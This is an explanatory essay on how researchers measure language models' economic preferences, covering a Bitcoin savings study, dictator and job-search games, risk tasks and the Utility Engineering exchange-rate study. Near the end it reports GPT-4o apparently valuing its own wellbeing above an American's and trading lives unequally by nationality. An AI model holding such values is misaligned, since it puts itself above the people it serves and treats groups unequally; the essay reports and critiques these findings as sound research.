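Bitcoin's overall share also depends on whose models the institute included. Every model has equal weight in the published figure, so Anthropic has a third of the total weight, DeepSeek 11% and each of the other four developers about 14%. If *w*_d is the weight of developer *d* and *p*_d is Bitcoin's average share among its models, the overall share is

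*p* = Σ_d *w*_d *p*_d, with weights that add up to 1.

The institute publishes the counts for every model, so anyone can try other weights.

| Weighting | Bitcoin | Stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| Every model equal, as published | 48.3 | 33.2 |
| Every developer equal | 43.8 | 36.9 |
| Only the highest-ranked model from each developer | 41.1 | 35.8 |
| Without OpenAI, every model equal | 51.9 | 31.0 |
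| Without Anthropic, every model equal | 38.4 | 41.3 |
| Without Anthropic, every developer equal | 38.9 | 40.9 |

The third row uses the ranking of model capability that the institute took from the firm Artificial Analysis. Bitcoin leads in every row that includes Anthropic, but its lead shrinks from 15 points to between five and seven when developers have equal weight. Without Anthropic, stablecoins come first, and 13 of the remaining 24 models chose them most often, while 11 chose Bitcoin. Stablecoins would still have led if the institute had added one average Anthropic model to those 24, but adding two would have put Bitcoin ahead.

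Anthropic's models are as relevant as any other company's, so none of this is a reason to exclude them. The right weights depend on the claim. Equal weights are fine for describing these 36 models, but for the institute's forecast of demand from AI agents, each model's weight should reflect how many agents run on it and how much money they handle. The study has no such data, and Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest Anthropic model, affects the published figure as much as Claude Opus 4.6 does.

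### Why 9,072 replies are not 9,072 observations

The usual margin of error for a share *p* based on *n* independent replies is

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

"Eliciting Economic and Monetary Preferences from Language Models" gives a margin of error of about ±1 percentage point for Bitcoin's overall share, but replies from the same model resemble each other. Claude Opus 4.5 chose Bitcoin in 91.3% of its replies and GPT-5 Mini in 17.1%, so further replies from either model add little information about models in general.

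Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for data of this kind. Let *s*_ic be 1 if reply *i* in cluster *c* chose Bitcoin and 0 if it did not, and let *s̄* be the overall share. The clustered standard error is

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (*s*_ic − *s̄*)(*s*_jc − *s̄*)),

where SE is the ordinary standard error. The added term grows when replies in the same cluster lie on the same side of the average. Miller applies the formula to test questions that share a passage of text, and on one reading test it made the standard error three times as large.

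Here the clusters are models. Because every model gave the same number of replies, the calculation reduces, almost exactly, to treating the 36 model shares *p*_m as the data:

SE = √(Σ_m (*p*_m − *p̄*)² / (36 × 35)).

The share of replies choosing Bitcoin varies across the 36 models with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Dividing by the square root of 36 gives a standard error of 3.5 points and a margin of about ±7 points, so the range for the average share is roughly 41% to 55%. The 9,072 replies estimate how often models in general choose Bitcoin about as precisely as 200 independent replies would.

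By the same method, Bitcoin's 15-point lead over stablecoins has a margin of error of about ±11 points, so the lead exceeds its margin. Counting each developer, rather than each model, as one unit is arguably fairer because models from one company share data and training methods. With only six developers, weighted equally, Bitcoin's lead is 7 points, well within a margin of about ±27.

Someone who cares only about these 36 models and 28 scenarios can ignore most of this uncertainty, since the institute tested all of them. The wider margins apply to the claim that AI agents prefer Bitcoin, which extends to models and situations outside the study. These margins are only a rough guide, because the institute chose the models and scenarios by judgement rather than at random.

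The scenarios are clusters too, and each function of money has only seven. The institute does not publish results by scenario, so outsiders can't calculate this part of the error. Suppose Bitcoin's share was 100% in the four loaded savings scenarios and 51% in the three open ones. Treating each scenario as one data point would give a margin of about ±24 points around 79.1%. The upper limit would exceed 100%, which is impossible, so the standard formula is unsuitable for so few cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on the central limit theorem, the mathematical basis of these margins, with fewer than a few hundred data points.

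Repeating the same questions more often would barely help, because the institute already has nine answers to each. In a worked example by Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions, collecting nine answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average by 59%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by 67%. Fifty savings scenarios with two replies each would take less computing than the second half of the institute's temperature runs and give far more information about how models save.

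## Estimating preferences from games, lotteries and job offers

The Bitcoin Policy Institute had to sort, group and weight the models' replies because they were in prose. Experimental economists usually avoid this work by setting a task with stated payoffs, in which each answer is a number or a yes or no. They write a formula for how much someone values each outcome, leave one or two parameters unknown, and estimate the values that make the observed choices most likely. For example, if someone gives a stranger half of $100, a formula that penalises unequal outcomes will predict her choice better than one that counts only her own money, even if she has never said that she dislikes inequality.

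This approach needs no model judge, and researchers can compare its estimates across models and with people. But software will fit a "fairness" or "patience" parameter to almost any set of answers, and a parameter measures what its name suggests only if the formula resembles how the chooser decides.

### Consistency across budgets

One safeguard is to check first whether any utility function fits the choices. For budget choices, researchers can test this with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. The shopper who bought bread and tea in two different weeks, with their prices swapped in the second, violated the axiom because each week she spent 10 when the other week's basket would have cost her only 8.

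The axiom gives a pass or a fail, so an error of a penny counts as much as a large one. Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* measures the size of the error. The analyst multiplies every budget by a number *e* between 0 and 1, and treats the chosen basket *x*ᵏ as revealed preferred to *y* only if

*p*ᵏ·*y* ≤ *e* × *p*ᵏ·*x*ᵏ.

The index is the largest *e* at which the contradiction disappears. The shopper's two choices contradict each other whenever 8 is less than 10*e*, so her index is 0.8. Roughly, her purchases make sense if she wasted up to a fifth of her money.

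*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can equal 1 even when choices violate the axiom, if one basket costs exactly as much as the budget. Suppose that in week two the shopper had bought three packets of tea, not two, with her four loaves. That basket would have cost 10 at week-one prices, exactly what she spent that week, and her first basket would have cost 8 at week-two prices, less than the 11 she spent. Her choices still conflict, but the index is 1 because the conflict disappears with even slightly smaller budgets, when she could not have afforded the second basket in week one.

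Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, applied the test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They told it to act as a human decision maker and spend 100 points on two goods, at 25 different pairs of prices. They ran these 25 choices 100 times for each of four pairs of goods, and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. The table shows average efficiency scores.

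| Goods | Humans | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The task could detect inconsistency, since 99.9% of simulated choosers who picked at random broke the axiom. GPT scored above the human average on all four pairs. But its scores fell when Chen and colleagues replaced "1 point = X units" with "Y points = 1 unit", which left every budget unchanged, and when they listed eleven possible purchases instead of letting the model name any amount. People's scores also fell, but by less.

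Chen and colleagues also estimated GPT's preferences, which were oddly similar across tasks. In all four tasks, the best-fitting utility was close to √*a* + √*b*, where *a* and *b* are the amounts of the two goods, even though the goods ranged from risky assets to tomatoes. The human estimates varied much more from task to task. A chooser with this utility splits its points in proportion to the exchange rates. If a point buys three units of one good or one unit of the other, the chooser spends 75 points on the first and 25 on the second. GPT could have followed this rule without regard to what the goods were, and it would have scored almost perfectly.

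The rule may also explain why GPT's purchases of risky assets and dated payments almost stopped responding to price when the price wording changed. Splitting points in proportion to the newly printed numbers means buying equal amounts of both goods whatever they cost. The rule can't explain the lower efficiency scores, however, because always buying equal amounts is also a consistent way to choose.

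Newer models did not always score higher. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four of them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B scored between 0.953 and 0.994. A multiple-choice format lowered the scores of the two small models but not of the two large ones. In a separate set of economic games, however, the same format change altered all four models' choices about half the time. A model can therefore be consistent within each format and still choose differently between formats. The models could also see their earlier answers as they worked through the 25 budgets, which makes it easier to repeat a rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that in such tests models can look rational in some narrow domains and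 fragile in others.

### Dividing a pot of money

Cook and colleagues went beyond testing for consistency and estimated how much weight models place on other people's payoffs. They tested ten models that anyone can download: three from Mistral, three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, Google's Gemma 3, AllenAI's OLMo 2, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick.

The main task is a version of the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a share *p* of a pot. If B accepts, A keeps the rest, and if B refuses, A keeps the whole pot. A therefore loses nothing from a refusal, and a purely selfish player offers nothing.

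As a check, the models also played the pie game, in which A divides the pot and B chooses which part to take. Even a selfish A should divide equally, because B will take the larger part. Most models' average offers were close to half. Gemma 3 offered nothing in the dictator game, so its offers evidently depended on the rules. OLMo 2 offered about half in both games, which could reflect a concern for fairness or a habit of writing "0.5" whenever a prompt mentions a pot to divide. Chen and colleagues raised this possibility for GPT-3.5, since "50-50 split" is a common phrase in text about sharing money. The pie game cannot detect such a habit, because half is the right offer in that game.

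To turn offers into preferences, Cook and colleagues used a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. With the whole pot equal to 1, the value of an offer to Player A is

*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − α · max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − β · max(2*p* − 1, 0).

The first term is the money A keeps. The second is a penalty for ending up ahead of B, and the third is a penalty for ending up behind.

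Suppose A considers raising an offer from 20% to 30%. A gives up 0.1 of the pot, and A's lead over B shrinks from 0.6 to 0.4, which reduces the penalty by 0.2α. The increase is worthwhile only if 0.2α is greater than 0.1, which means α is above 0.5. The same threshold applies to any increase up to an equal split. Beyond an equal split, a higher offer costs A money and increases inequality. The best offer is therefore nothing if α is below 0.5 and half the pot if α is above it, so 30% is not the best offer in either case.

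Actual offers vary, so the model also needs noise. Cook and colleagues allowed offers in steps of a tenth, from nothing to the whole pot, and added a random amount to the value of each. With the standard choice of random distribution, the probability of an offer is

P(*p*) = exp(*v*(*p*) / λ) / Σ_q exp(*v*(*q*) / λ),

where *q* runs over all the possible offers and λ sets the amount of noise. This is the formula by which a language model picks its next token, with λ in place of temperature. A random-utility model of this kind can also place many different outcomes on one scale. Here, the software searches for the α, β and λ that make all of a model's offers together as probable as possible.

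Mistral v0.3 has an estimated log α of 0.596, so its α is about 1.8, far above the threshold. The fitted α is between 1.5 and 3.7 for seven of the other models and about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied. Cook and colleagues compare these figures with a human average log α of −0.86, or an α of 0.42. A person with that α would keep everything, so most of the models appear more averse to inequality than people are.

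That comparison uses the wrong human number, but correcting it strengthens the conclusion. Researchers usually call dislike of being behind "envy" and dislike of being ahead "guilt". The α in the formula above is guilt, but 0.42 matches the human figure for envy. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from human studies and found averages of 0.467 for envy and 0.331 for guilt. The earlier version, which Cook and colleagues cite, gave averages of 0.426 and 0.290. Both guilt figures are well below 0.5.

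An average also doesn't show how much people differ. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, conclude that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference and only a minority are purely selfish. By that standard, Gemma 3 is as unusual as the models that always split equally.

The fit is less impressive than it looks. For Mistral v0.3, the fitted parameters give a probability of only about 45% to an equal split and most of the rest to offers of 30%, 40% and 60%. Phi 4 Reasoning offered about 36% on average in one version of the game, which the formula can explain only as noise or as a mixture of selfish and equal offers. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can fit essentially any behaviour in this game. They also call the preferences consistent because the size of the pot made no real difference, but the prompts asked for a proportion, so a model that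 always writes the same proportion would also pass that test.

Two other studies fitted the same formula to the ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found more guilt and less envy in models than in people. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for a Gemma model, which accepted any positive offer and had an estimated guilt of 0.542. The formula's prediction switches from pure selfishness to equal sharing when guilt rises above 0.5, so a small error in this estimate could reverse it.

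### Adviser, player and currency trader

Cook and colleagues described the dictator game in three ways. In one, the model advised Player A. In another, the prompt told it "You are Player A". In the third, the user wrote that "a pot must be divided between us", which made the user the recipient. The table gives the approximate average offer, as a percentage of the pot, for prompts that did not ask for reasons.

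| Model | Advising Player A | Playing against Player B | Sharing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 45 | 46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 44 | 16 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 51 | 29 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 44 | 36 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 47 | 34 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 45 | 54 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

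Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1% as an adviser but offered 46% when it shared with the user. Only the adviser's prompt says that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible. A model that follows this instruction should recommend offering nothing, whatever it would do in A's place. The gap could therefore come from the stated goal as well as the role, so it doesn't establish that the model is more selfish on a client's behalf than on its own. Separating the two effects would require an adviser prompt that omits the goal or a player prompt that includes it.

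The difference between the two player prompts is easier to interpret because neither states a goal. Llama 4 Maverick gave the user 20% and an anonymous Player B almost nothing, as one might expect of an assistant trained to please its users. The two Mistral Small models gave more to Player B than to the user, so no general rule about generosity towards the user fits the data.

Cook and colleagues then disguised the game. In one version, a traveller has Japanese yen to exchange and can offer them to an acquaintance at a discount of *p*. If the acquaintance declines, a currency service pays the full price. The payoffs have the same structure as before, and the traveller earns most by offering no discount. Phi 4 Reasoning's average offer fell from 30% with the original adviser prompt to 16%, and OLMo 2's fell from 53% to 39%. Asking OLMo 2 for its reasons cut its discount by another 21 points.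 Phi 4's offer did not change, and it in effect advised selling the yen at about half price. When the seller became a professional currency trader, both Llama 4 models offered no discount.

The study attributes the shift partly to social distance, which also reduces giving among people. In a small test of this, some prompts in the yen version made the buyer the traveller's best friend, but this changed the average discount by no more than about two points in any model. A simpler explanation is that the money no longer looks shared. A prompt that says two people "must divide" a sum suggests a fair division, while someone selling her own yen has no obvious duty to give any away. The reframing didn't make every model more selfish. Gemma 3 offered nothing in the original game but offered about 13% as a rent reduction in a version about a landlord and a tenant.

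Assigned personas mattered much less. The researchers gave the models descriptions of 60 fictional Americans, such as a 54-year-old secretary named Kayla, and collected about 25,000 offers from each model. Differences between personas explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% for the other models. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant named Kathleen, still offered 45% and justified the offer in accounting terms.

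For more direct control, Cook and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the activity each prompt produced. The difference between the two recordings is a list of numbers called a control vector. Adding a multiple of it at each step of processing should push the model towards self-interest, and subtracting it should push it towards fairness.

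Adding the vectors changed offers in the dictator game, although the researchers had built them entirely from the currency-trader version. Larger multiples moved offers towards zero, and negative ones towards half. Even Gemma 3 began to share under extreme settings. This suggests that the models represent the contrast between selfish and fair behaviour similarly across two quite different scenarios. But the researchers made the vectors from instructions to be fair or selfish, so adding them may work much like adding the instructions. The results don't show which way a model would lean without the vectors or instructions.

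### Job offers and patience

Saving for five years depends on patience, which Cook and colleagues also tried to measure. They used John McCall's 1970 model of job search, in which an unemployed worker receives a benefit *b* and one job offer each day. She can accept the offer and earn the offered wage every day from then on, or refuse it and wait for another.

A patient worker holds out for more. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar received tomorrow, and let *w*\* be the reservation wage, the lowest wage she will accept. Refusing a job at *w*\* costs her *w*\* − *b* today. In return, a new offer may exceed *w*\*. Let *G* be the average excess, counting offers below *w*\* as zero. At the reservation wage the cost and the expected benefit are equal:

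*w*\* − *b* = δ*G* / (1 − δ), so δ = (*w*\* − *b*) / (*w*\* − *b* + *G*).

Suppose the benefit is 100 and offers of 120, 160 and 200 are equally likely. If the lowest wage a worker would take is 120, *G* is 40 and δ is 20/60, or about 0.33. If it is 160, *G* is about 13.3 and δ is about 0.82. A worker who refuses 120 and accepts 160 must have a δ between those values, and more closely spaced offers would narrow the range.

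The researchers asked each model about a series of wages, while varying the benefit, the average wage, the spread of wages and the daily chance that the worker dies. They looked for a wage at which the answers switched from mostly no to mostly yes, allowing for occasional mistakes. Gemma 3 nearly always had such a threshold. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost every offer and rarely had a threshold.

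A threshold does not always give a discount factor, because many models would accept some jobs that paid less than the unemployment benefit, which no degree of patience can justify. Judging by the number of cases in the study's regressions, the researchers could calculate a discount factor for about 81% of Gemma 3's thresholds, 68% of Phi 4's and 43% of Phi 4 Reasoning's. The share was lower for both versions of Phi 4 that reason before answering than for the ordinary one.

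The estimated discount factors were unstable. Model averages ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the standard deviation for the same model and prompt was usually 0.2 to 0.3. The estimates also changed with the scenario. When the prompt described a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset, the estimate rose by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and fell by 0.38 for Phi 4.

Even the highest averages are hard to interpret as patience. With a daily discount factor of 0.8, $100 in ten days is worth about $11 today. The job-search prompt also told the model to maximise its lifetime income, which leaves no reason to discount future income except for the risk of dying. A low δ may simply mean that the model accepted jobs too early to maximise that income.

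A standardised increase in the benefit raised Gemma 3's threshold by 26, and one in the average wage raised it by 30, but the same increase in the chance of death lowered it by only 0.3. Several other models also ignored the chance of death, although a higher chance should make a worker less willing to wait. The models may have compared each offer with the benefit and the average wage without working out the value of waiting.

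Cook and colleagues conclude that preferences become less coherent as tasks become more complex. That may be true, but the two tasks also differ in how easily a model can fail them, because the fairness formula can fit almost any offer while the job-search formula rules out many patterns of answers. Steering was also less reliable in the job-search task. It moved Phi 4's estimated discount factor over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3's.

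### Lotteries and portfolios

Economists often describe attitudes to risk with a utility function that has *constant relative risk aversion*:

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − θ) / (1 − θ), or log *x* when θ = 1.

Someone with θ = 0 cares only about the average payoff, and a higher θ means more caution. The Hong Kong lottery from earlier offers 800 for certain or an even chance of 50 or 2,000. The gamble pays 1,025 on average, so a person with θ = 0 takes it. With θ = 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of the payoff. The certain 800 scores 28.3 and the gamble averages 25.9, so a person with θ = 0.5 takes the 800. The preferred option changes at a θ of about 0.33. One choice shows only whether the chooser's θ is above or below 0.33, and a series of lotteries with different switching points gives a closer estimate.

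This formula causes trouble when researchers add random noise. As θ becomes very large, the difference in utility between two gambles can shrink towards zero. An extremely cautious chooser then looks like someone who flips a coin, and two very different values of θ can predict the same choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* avoids the problem with a different formula for a portfolio that has average return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent:

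*V* = μ − *k*(σ² + μ²).

Here *k* measures risk aversion. Consider one portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 30%. The second returns 7 percentage points more, but its term in brackets is 1,044, compared with 125 for the first. The second therefore scores higher only if *k* is below 7/919, or about 0.0076.

In June 2026, the study gave such choices to twelve models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama. Each had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. All twelve had a positive *k*, meaning they were risk-averse, perhaps partly because developers train them to be careful. Estimates of *k* ranged from about 0.003 for two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. In the example, those two Qwen models would choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral 3 would choose the safer one.

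Every model also preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk to one that was worse on both. But the strength of a preference between two portfolios often changed when the researchers added a third that was clearly worse than either. In Gemma 4, the typical shift multiplied the odds between the original two by about 15. A shift of this size rarely reverses a strong preference but can easily decide a close one. The researchers also set risk aversion deliberately by retraining a small Llama model towards two chosen values of *k*, and its choices matched those targets closely.

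The March savings study could not have measured risk aversion this way because its scenarios stated no returns or risks. A model that names Bitcoin may tolerate large price swings, or it may expect the price to rise so much that even a cautious saver would buy. The portfolio task rules out the second explanation by stating the average return.

### When a model recognises the experiment

Economists have written about the dictator game and job search for decades, and much of that writing is in language models' training data. Cook and colleagues warn that a model that recognises a question may act more like an economics student than a participant, and answer with what the literature reports. In their early tests, many models immediately identified McCall's job search problem. Models also drew on published research to explain their offers in the dictator game.

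Some models apparently mistook the game for the ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves the proposer with nothing. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% partly on the grounds that offers of that size are "commonly accepted". Gemma 3, which offered nothing or almost nothing, wrote, "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing." Mistral Small's accountant gave as a reason that both sides should have an incentive to accept. These are good reasons in the ultimatum game, but in the game that Cook and colleagues described, a refusal would have given Player A the whole pot. A model that misread the rules may have offered 40% out of caution, which would be counted as a dislike of inequality in the fitted α. The explanations may not be what caused the offers, but they are a good reason to doubt that α measures dislike of inequality.

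Researchers usually disguise a task to keep models from recognising it, and the models' written reasoning suggests that the currency versions worked partly by making them rely less on the literature. But the disguise also changed who owned the money and why anyone would give it away, so the change in offers cannot measure recognition alone. The effect of recognition is also hard to isolate in the job-search results. Cook and colleagues suggest that the gap between the job and asset versions might reflect knowledge of McCall's solution. However, knowing that solution should make a model with a low discount factor wait longer, and OLMo 2 and Phi 4 waited less in the version they were more likely to recognise.

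George Gui and Olivier Toubia, whose work Cook and colleagues discuss, recommend the opposite approach of telling the model how the experiment varies. This may help when researchers use models to simulate people, but it looks risky when they study the model's own preferences, because gpt-oss-120B produced the textbook pattern of choices about gains and losses mainly when the prompt named the experiment.

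A better test would still ask the model to share money but change the payoffs so that the textbook answer of half is wrong. For example, every dollar that Player A gives away could become three dollars for Player B. If A gives 25%, both players then end up with 75% of the original pot. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, giving up to that point raises A's utility whenever α exceeds 0.25, so every model with a fitted α above 1 should offer 25%. A model that has merely learned to answer "half" would still offer 50%, which would leave Player B with three times as much as Player A.

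## Fitting one scale of value to many paired choices

Formulas for fairness, patience and risk need outcomes measured in money or some other quantity, so researchers cannot use them to compare $5,000 with a pet parrot or a fall in world poverty. To compare such outcomes, they show a model two at a time, ask which it prefers, and look for a single scale of value that reproduces the answers. Once the scale includes money, they can also calculate how many dollars the model would trade for a parrot or a human life.

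### From paired answers to a scale

The usual method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published it in 1927. He assumed that the value a person places on something varies from one occasion to the next around a fixed average. Let outcome *x* have average value μ_x and standard deviation σ_x. If the values of *x* and *y* vary independently and follow normal distributions, the chooser picks *x* over *y* with probability

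P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. This is a random-utility model, like the one for offers in the dictator game, with a different shape of noise.

Here are three invented outcomes:

| Outcome | Average value μ | Standard deviation σ |
|---|---|---|
| A secondhand bicycle | 0 | 0.6 |
| $500 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
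| A weekend in Paris | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The chooser picks the $500 over the bicycle with probability Φ(0.5 / 0.67), or 77%, and the weekend in Paris over the $500 with probability Φ(0.5 / 0.85), or 72%. The gap in average value is 0.5 in both pairs, but the second probability is lower because the value of the weekend varies more than the value of the bicycle. The chooser picks the weekend over the bicycle 84% of the time.

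Researchers work backward from the percentages, using software to search for the averages and standard deviations that come closest to reproducing them. Each outcome has an average and a standard deviation, but the zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so three outcomes leave four unknowns and only three percentages to determine them. Five outcomes give ten percentages for eight unknowns, which is enough to test whether one scale fits the answers.

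Choices contradict a single scale of value most clearly when they form a cycle. Under Thurstone's formula, a model chooses *x* over *y* more than half the time only if μ_x is greater than μ_y. If a model usually takes the $500 over the bicycle, Paris over the $500 and the bicycle over Paris, no set of averages can fit its choices. Preferences without such cycles are *transitive*. They are *complete* if, for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A chooser whose preferences over a finite list are transitive and complete behaves as if it gave each outcome a number and always preferred the outcome with the higher number.

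### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied this method on a large scale in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 outcomes, including "You receive $10", "You receive a kayak", a rise of two percentage points in American interest rates and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They presented two outcomes at a time as observations about the state of the world and asked which implied state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each model answered every selected pair ten times in each order.

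The researchers fitted each scale using 8,965 of the list's 124,750 possible pairs, about 7%. After each round of questions, software chose new pairs whose outcomes looked close in value and had rarely come up. It then fitted 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for every outcome. To test the scale, the researchers drew other pairs at random and checked whether the model usually chose the outcome with the higher average.

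The version published at the NeurIPS conference compares GPT-4o with a program that flips a coin:

| Measure | Coin flips | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Unseen pairs predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Logarithm of the probability of a cycle | −0.484 | −1.61 |

Confidence is the share of replies that went to the more popular outcome in a pair. Coin flips would average above 50% because 20 flips rarely split evenly.

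Mazeika and colleagues report results for 18 open models and five proprietary ones, although an appendix to the first version lists 28 open models. The fitted scale was more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge (correlation 0.756). Higher-scoring models also showed greater confidence and fewer cycles. They describe this as coherence emerging "with scale", but their graphs plot test scores rather than model size.

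The study reports that the probability of a cycle drops below 1% for the largest models, but its figure for GPT-4o is higher. It gives the logarithm of GPT-4o's probability as −1.61, which is 2.5% in base 10 or 20% in natural logarithms, and does not state which base it uses. GPT-4o had the highest MMLU score of the 21 models in the study's comparison of utilities, so the 1% must refer to other models or to a different calculation. Even 2.5% is far below the rate that coin flips would produce.

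The 92% overall accuracy doesn't show how well the scale predicts close choices, such as a Treasury bill against a bank deposit, which are the ones a researcher interested in savings cares about. Pairs drawn at random from such a varied list are often easy, such as an asteroid impact against a horse. A scale that only separated disasters, small gifts and great benefits would predict many of them.

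Confidence is also a doubtful measure of completeness, because a model with complete preferences can still be indifferent between two options. Preferences are incomplete if the model cannot compare some pair at all, and a prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" can't reveal this. Improving one option slightly is one way to look for such a pair. If a model is indifferent between a car and $3,000, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. If it still doesn't choose consistently at $3,100 or $3,500, it may have no definite way to compare cars with money.

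Mazeika and colleagues did something similar with larger steps. GPT-4o answered "A" whether the car or the $3,000 came first. In both orders, it chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They conclude that a model expresses indifference by choosing the same letter in both orders. The fitted scales predicted choices better when the researchers averaged over the two orders, which counts such answers as ties. This is good evidence that a model can have consistent preferences even when order affects some of its answers, though the gap between $1,000 and $10,000 is too wide to distinguish indifference from an inability to compare.

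Two further results support the idea of an underlying scale. Models with higher MMLU scores tended to value a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, closer to the average value of its possible results. The researchers also trained simple linear formulas to predict an outcome's value from a model's internal activity. These did little better than chance for a Llama model with one billion parameters, but nearly matched the fitted scale for larger models. The activity must contain whatever determines the answers, so the notable finding is that a simple formula could extract it. This does not show that the same values would guide the model under a different prompt.

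### How fitted curves become exchange rates

To compare quantities of different goods, the study asked about several amounts of each one. It then fitted a curve to the value of *N* units of good *X*:

*U*_X(*N*) = *a*_X ln *N* + *b*_X.

The logarithm means that each doubling adds the same amount of value, so the second million dollars adds less than the first. To find how many units of good *i* equal a given amount of good *j*, the analyst sets the two curves equal and solves:

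*N*_i = exp((*a*_j ln *N*_j + *b*_j − *b*_i) / *a*_i).

Suppose the curve for dollars is 0.25 ln *N* − 2 and the curve for cars is 0.5 ln *N* + 0.1. One car is worth exp(2.1 / 0.25), or about $4,400. Two cars are worth about $17,800, four times as much as one, because the curve for cars is steeper. A single exchange rate therefore describes two goods accurately only if their curves have the same slope. Mazeika and colleagues combined comparisons in both directions to obtain one rate for each pair of goods, and left out goods whose curves fit the data poorly.

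The study's main exchange rates concern lives and wellbeing rather than money. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The study notes that the same model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

The exponential in the formula makes these rates very sensitive to small changes in fitted value. In the car example, raising the fitted value of a car by 0.1 raises its price by half, to about $6,600. With a slope of 0.25 for both nationalities, a gap of only 0.58 in fitted value produces a rate of ten to one. If each outcome also had a standard deviation of 0.5, the model would choose the Japanese life in about 79% of one-for-one comparisons. "Chooses the Japanese life four times out of five" and "trades ten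 Americans for one Japanese" would then describe the same data, though the second sounds much worse. The direct check is to offer the model ten American lives against one Japanese life and see whether it chooses each option about half the time.

Another difficulty is that the prompt offers a choice between observations, and the value of an observation depends on what the model already assumes about the world. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a model that believes cancer has already been cured and so places little value on learning it. Similarly, the value of "You receive $5,000" depends on how much the model assumes it already owns, and news that doctors saved ten people in one country does not imply that ten people died in another. If the prompt stated that the people not chosen would die, the choice would be closer to a trade.

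The rates might also reflect the groups' names more than how the models value the people in them. A commenter on *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, an online discussion of similar measurements, guesses that the models respond to the positive or negative tone that a group's name carries in the training text. If so, the values for "mother" and "father" should be closer than those for "women" and "men". Wu's "Bitstone" test addressed the same question for Bitcoin, and testing new names for the same groups would help to answer it here too.

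### A thousand dollars now or more later

The study's test of patience uses money throughout. It offered each model $1,000 immediately or a different sum after a delay of one to 60 months, with the later sum ranging from $500 to $30,000. For each delay *n*, the researchers estimated the multiple *M*(*n*) of $1,000 at which the model would be indifferent. The discount factor is 1 / *M*(*n*). They then compared two formulas:

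- exponential discounting, *D*(*n*) = δⁿ, in which each month of delay removes the same percentage of value
- hyperbolic discounting, *D*(*n*) = 1 / (1 + *kn*), in which each further month matters less

Suppose a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,500 in a year. The equivalent payment in five years would be about $7,600 under exponential discounting and $3,500 under hyperbolic discounting.

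The hyperbolic formula fit GPT-4o's answers closely, while the exponential formula fit them poorly. The hyperbolic formula's error fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.576. The first version of the study also reports that exponential fits become less accurate in more capable models, but that correlation is only 0.093. The main analysis excludes models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so it describes only models with a measurable pattern of patience.

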